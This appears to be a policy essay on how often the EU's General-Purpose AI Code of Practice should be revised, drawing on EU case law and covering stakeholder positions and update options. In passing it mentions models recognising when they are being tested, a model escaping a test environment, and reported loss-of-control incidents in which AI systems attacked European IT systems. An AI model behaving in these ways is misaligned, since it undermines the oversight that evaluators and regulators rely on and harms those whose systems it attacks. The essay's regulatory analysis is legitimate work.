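| Non-retroactivity | Judgment of its past conduct by the standards of the time | An exemption for conduct that continues after the change |

Suppose a company tests a model in January 2027 under the 2025 Code, and a revised Code in January 2028 requires signatories to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The Commission couldn't use the new requirement to fine the company over its 2027 tests. It could argue that Article 55 already required this measurement as part of the state of the art, but it would need evidence from 2027. If the model is still on the market in 2028, the company must keep assessing its risks and may have to test it again.

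A related limit applies to withdrawing the finding that the 2025 text is adequate. Hofmann writes that EU institutions generally can't revoke a lawful act that created rights for individuals. They can withdraw an unlawful one retroactively, but only within a reasonable time and with regard for people who relied on it. These rules may not apply directly, since the adequacy finding addresses providers in general. But they suggest that the Commission could end reliance on the old text from a future date, while cancelling the finding retroactively to August 2025 would be very difficult.

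### The pipe cartel

The Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005) shows how these principles work when the Commission changes its enforcement policy. Several companies had run a cartel in district heating pipes, and the Commission fined them using guidelines it had adopted after they broke the law.

The legal maximum was still 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the companies said that the Commission had previously based fines on sales of the product concerned and never set them above 10% of those sales. Under the new guidelines, fines started from basic amounts that reflected the gravity of the infringement. By the companies' account, the highest possible fine for a company with €50 million in pipe sales and €1 billion in total turnover would have risen from €5 million to €100 million.

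The Court rejected their complaint in four steps:

1. Companies can't legitimately expect the Commission to keep a policy that it has discretion to change. It may raise fines at any time within the legal limits if competition policy requires it.
2. Published guidelines still count as "law" for the ban on retroactive penalties. The lower court had assumed that they didn't, and the Court of Justice corrected it.
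3. The Commission can therefore apply a new policy to past infringements only if companies could reasonably have foreseen the change at the time. The Court expects businesses to be cautious and to take legal advice.
4. The pipe companies should have known that fines might rise, so the Commission had not broken the ban.

The companies lost, but the judgment also restricts the Commission. An authority that publishes rules about how it will act limits its own discretion, and if it departs from those rules, it risks breaching equal treatment or legitimate expectations. For example, the Court agreed that companies could rely on the Leniency Notice, in which the Commission had promised smaller fines to cartel members that cooperated. They could rely on the promised percentage reduction, but not on any particular way of calculating the fine.

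| In the pipe case | Closest equivalent for the Code | Likely result for a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier levels of fines | Lenient supervision in the first year | No right to the same leniency later |
| Published fining guidelines | The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | The Commission must follow them or justify a departure, but it can replace them |
| The Leniency Notice | The statement that the Commission *may* count commitments under the Code in a company's favour when setting a fine | A weaker claim, because "may" promises little |
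| A draft of the Leniency Notice | A draft of a revised Code | No protection, because everyone knows a draft can change |

### Where the comparison stops

The Commission wrote the fining guidelines, but independent experts wrote the Code, so the Court's reasoning applies most directly to the Commission's own publications, including its guidelines and its adequacy finding. A signatory could demand a very good explanation if the Commission fined it for doing exactly what the 2025 text describes, but it couldn't demand that the experts leave a measure unchanged.

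The Code is also voluntary, so a provider can decline a revised version, whereas a cartel member could not opt out of the fining guidelines. The provider mainly needs protection from the Commission ending reliance on the old text without warning.

Providers have a better case than the pipe companies in one respect. Those companies knew that cartels were illegal, and the guidelines only raised the fines. A revised Code could change what a company must do to comply with the law. A court would presumably examine more closely whether the company could have foreseen the change, and would have more sympathy for a company that had openly followed a text the Commission endorsed.

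The pipe companies also cited an earlier judgment, in which the Court had overturned a fine because the Commission had tolerated deliveries above quota for two years, then stopped without individually warning the company in good time. The Court said this reasoning did not apply to competition law. Nobody knows whether it would apply to the AI Act, where the Commission also supervises companies directly and fines them. Writing to each signatory before a change takes effect would take very little effort and would remove the risk of a fine being overturned on this ground.

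So the three principles mostly govern how the Commission introduces a revised Code. They don't settle how often it should revise one.

### The case for frequent updates

The argument for frequent updates has five premises, and people who agree with the first four can still reject the last.

1. **The Code is useful only if its measures fit the models that companies now release.** Few people would dispute this, since the Code exists to help providers meet legal duties that apply to those models.
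2. **Models change faster than a two-year cycle can follow.** If the AI Office opens a review every 24 months and a revision takes four to twelve months, the text will be 28 to 36 months old when companies get its replacement. One objection is that a better model doesn't make a rule obsolete. This is true of much of the Safety and Security chapter, which prescribes a procedure rather than a list of dangers. But the incidents of 2026 also exposed gaps in the procedure.
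3. **Flexible wording can't absorb all of these changes.** Defenders of the present text can point out that it already requires state-of-the-art tests. But no reading of "state of the art" would oblige companies to report each near miss.
4. **Only a formal update can close the remaining gaps for every signatory at once.** The Commission can order a single provider to take safety measures, but it needs evidence of a serious risk from that provider's model, and by then the damage may have happened.
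5. **Closing the gaps early is worth the disruption.** This depends on the gap. A short notice whenever a model escapes from a test environment would be cheap for companies and could warn officials of a danger that several of them share. An updated list of recommended benchmarks would bring much less benefit, because it would soon be out of date again.

The argument therefore supports some early changes, but not a habit of rewriting the Code every few months.

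### The case for a stable text

Companies have begun to organise their public commitments around the 2025 text. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A company has to recheck such a comparison whenever the text changes.

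The largest developers already reassess their Frameworks every year and update some Model Reports every six months, so a modest annual change to the Code would add little work for them. A small company that follows only the Transparency and Copyright chapters has no such routine and fewer lawyers, so the practical case for stability is stronger for those two chapters than for the Safety and Security chapter.

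The AI Office needs stability too, as its first formal requests for information, dated 24 August 2026, illustrate. Mätzler remarks that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Office expected companies to have signed the Code or followed its chapters in another way, checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, drafted the necessary documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

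Because there was only one version of the Code, officials could use its three chapters as a common basis for comparing the answers, even those from companies that hadn't signed. If the Code had changed twice in the previous year, the Office would first have had to ask each signatory which version it was following. If the Code changed every six months, an investigation into 18 months of conduct would span three or four versions.

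A fixed text also helps the Commission defend a fine. *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (Diaz Abad, 2023) quotes the 2017 *Vaditrans* judgment, in which the Court said that EU legislation must clearly define offences and their penalties. Article 55 of the Act uses general terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity. A fine would still rest on the Act, but the Commission could point to the Code to show that a company had known what adequate protection involved. That evidence would be much less convincing if the measure had been added three weeks before the company's conduct.

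However, a fixed text can still be current. Officials can work with several versions if each has a clear starting date. A requirement that shifts without a date, as "at least state-of-the-art" does, would cause them more trouble. An update that required companies to report a specific figure, such as how often their models recognised that they were being tested, would therefore make the rules more predictable.

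It also makes sense to wait for more enforcement experience when it isn't yet clear whether a measure failed or a company ignored it, because rewriting a sound measure would achieve nothing. But some gaps are obvious from the text alone, and the AI Office's inquiries won't reveal anything new about them.

### What campaigners, advisers and industry ask for

The open letter that three AI policy organisations and their allies sent to EU leaders in November 2026 puts enforcement first. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories, who include the researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They want the Commission to follow up its requests for information by using all its powers, including evaluating models, fining companies and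 removing models from the market.

Despite their worry, the letter's signatories do not demand new rules. New measures would have the same weakness they see in the present ones if they also relied on companies' unchecked claims, for example about computing power and test results. But even if the present Code were fully enforced, companies would not have to report every near miss, so the letter is an argument for enforcing the Code before revising it.

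The Commission also defends the existing rules. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that the EU considers the Act powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. In the same week, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. If the AI Office is short of staff for enforcement, it would have even fewer for frequent revisions.

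The Commission's advisers want both enforcement and change. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommend effective enforcement of the Act and warn against compromising existing legislation. They also say that regulation should evolve with the technology and that a safety system should learn from failures and near misses. The advice concerns AI regulation in general and doesn't favour a particular timetable for the Code, but the point about near misses is relevant to one of the Code's clearest gaps.

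Industry groups have mostly asked for simpler or later rules. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), European digital associations called for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text while experts were still drafting it. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that nearly 50 chief executives asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause on some of the Act's obligations, including those for general-purpose models. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), a coalition of 59 leaders from business, science and technology made "Simplification over Suffocation" its first priority.

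These groups were not responding to a proposal to revise the finished Code, so their views on one can only be inferred. They would probably resist additional measures. But the chief executives complained of "unclear" and overlapping rules, and a revision that made the Code clearer or shorter would answer part of that complaint.

### Companies that can walk away

A company that can refuse to sign a revised Code can also threaten to refuse while experts are still drafting it. The AI Office wants the leading developers to sign, so the experts may be tempted to drop anything the most reluctant developers won't accept. More frequent revisions would give companies more chances to make this threat.

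The first drafting process gave critics some reason to worry. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), participants objected that the third draft had made assessing several risks voluntary and listed them in an appendix. These included risks to fundamental rights and the creation of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This doesn't prove that companies forced the change. The final Code still doesn't include risks to fundamental rights among its four specified risks.

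Companies' threat to leave the Code has become less powerful since August 2026, because the Commission can now fine a company that leaves and then fails to comply with the Act. A company will compare the cost of a new measure with the cost of refusing it. If a measure would cost €3 million a year and refusing it would cost €1 million a year in extra legal work and answers to officials, the company would refuse on cost alone. Refusing may cost almost nothing if companies can stay on the 2025 text indefinitely.

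The Commission could change this calculation by setting a date after which it no longer accepts the old text. It shouldn't go much further, because if refusing the new text became ruinous, the Code would be voluntary only in name. Companies that say the Code goes beyond the Act would then have a stronger argument.

The size of a revision also affects the bargaining. Companies can easily reject an unwelcome measure proposed on its own, whereas a larger package can combine it with changes they want, such as a simpler documentation form. But a company could also reject a package of useful measures because it dislikes one of them. I expect packages to work better for controversial measures and small updates to work better for technical ones.

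The AI Office also doesn't need every company to sign, because the Act binds those that refuse. A strong Code that one large company rejects would often be more useful to officials than a weak one that all of them sign, because they could still use it as a benchmark for judging how that company complies with the Act.

### Policy choices in a technical text

Unelected experts wrote the Code, and some of their decisions were political. They required every signatory to fully assess the risk of cyberattacks but not, for example, the risk of discrimination. They also let companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, whose subtitle refers to "hidden policy choices", expected the AI Office to make other political decisions.

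Critics of the drafting disagreed about whether the rules were too strict or too lenient. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that members of civil society were leading the working groups and that the rules risked being "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had led the negotiations for Parliament and for the Council's Spanish presidency, signed a letter asking Commissioner Virkkunen to reject any code that didn't reflect the Act's core principles.

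The drafters didn't need a consensus among participants, so they could keep a measure that most participants opposed. They signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from discussing details of the drafting without the AI Office's permission until July 2030. Outsiders therefore have trouble finding out why a particular measure changed.

Defenders of the process can reply that the experts couldn't impose anything, because the Commission had to find the text adequate and each company had to sign it. This is a good answer to companies, but it is less satisfying for people a dangerous model might harm, because they neither sign the Code nor vote on it. Parliament's negotiators could write to the Commissioner but could not block the text.

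Frequent revisions would make the problem worse. A large company has the resources to follow a consultation every six months, but a small children's charity probably doesn't. Later versions might therefore reflect the views of a narrower group than the original did, even if every consultation were open to all.

One remedy is to treat political and technical changes differently. Decisions about which risks every company must assess, or how much risk is acceptable, should wait for a full review with broad consultation. The AI Office could update reporting forms and measurement methods more often.

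The line between technical changes and those that need a full review isn't always clear. A seemingly technical change to the recommended benchmarks could make more models count as "similarly safe" and so exempt them from independent testing. The AI Office should publish the reasons for each technical change and say which models it would affect. Any change that would relax a safeguard should go through the full review.

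### Five ways to organise updates

The AI Office could combine several approaches. Of those in the table, the drafters or the Commission have put forward three, and the other two are only possibilities.

| Option | Who has proposed it | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | The drafters in their third draft and the safety chapter's chairs; the Commission has promised a review at least every two years | Companies and officials know when to prepare | A gap discovered just after a review stays open for years |
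| Emergency updates | The drafters and the chairs; the Commission hasn't adopted the idea | The public gets a fast response to a grave danger | Companies get no notice and outsiders no say |
| Numbered versions with transition periods | Nobody officially; a possibility | Everyone knows which text applies and when | Officials must supervise two versions for a time |
| Stable core with technical annexes | Nobody officially; *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* suggested separate modules | Technical details can change without reopening every dispute | Political choices can slip into an annex |
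| Guidance alone | The drafters wanted guidance between reviews, not instead of them | The AI Office can act quickly | Companies face new expectations that they never signed, and real gaps stay open |

A fixed review cycle is worth keeping because it gives everyone a date by which to collect evidence. Two years is a reasonable maximum, particularly for the Transparency and Copyright chapters. For the safety chapter, the AI Office should also publish what would lead it to open a review early, to help companies foresee one. A serious incident at a company that had followed the relevant measures would be one sensible trigger.

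**Emergency updates** are the weakest option, because companies would have to agree to them in advance and the Commission already has stronger powers over a dangerous model. If the drafters still wanted them, they could limit any temporary measure to, say, six months, but companies would be wary of signing even that.

Numbered versions would solve several problems. For example, the Commission could publish version 1.1 on 1 October 2027 and continue to accept version 1.0 until 1 April 2028. A signatory could adopt the new text at any time in those six months, and officials would judge its earlier conduct by the version it was following at the time. Companies would know exactly which version applied to them, and they couldn't use the old text to avoid a new measure indefinitely. The AI Office would have to supervise two versions for six months, which is a manageable burden.

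A stable core with technical annexes would suit the safety chapter best. The core would contain the commitments, the list of specified risks and the rule that companies must find a model's risks acceptable before releasing it. The annexes would cover details such as reporting forms, examples of serious security breaches and what companies must measure about a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The Act already lets the Commission amend its annexes on documentation as technology develops.

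*The AI Act’s GPAI Code* proposed splitting the Code into separate texts on intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation, so that drafters could revise one without changing the others. The final Code's three chapters largely achieve this already, but dividing the Code by subject doesn't separate the parts of the safety chapter that become outdated quickly from those that don't.

If companies had to sign every new annex, frequent changes would leave them following a confusing mix of versions. They could instead agree in advance to accept changes within set limits, while keeping the right to object. The Commission would also have to decide whether its adequacy finding covered future annexes or each one needed a new assessment. A cautious start would be to update the annexes once a year, with a short consultation and a new assessment each time.

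Guidance alone works when the Code already covers a subject but companies disagree about what it requires. The European Commission's October report on Commitment 8 is an example. It focuses on the measure that asks companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) because that measure most needs clarification. Explaining it requires no new duty, so reopening the text would achieve little.

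The AI Office can also solve some problems itself. According to Mätzler, it has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. The chairs had asked for the whistleblower tool in 2025.

The best combination would be a two-year cycle for the core and annual changes to the annexes, with numbered versions of both and guidance issued between revisions. If the AI Office finds this too ambitious for its first revision, it should start with version numbers and end dates. These would take little effort and make every later change easier to introduce, whatever timetable the Office chose.
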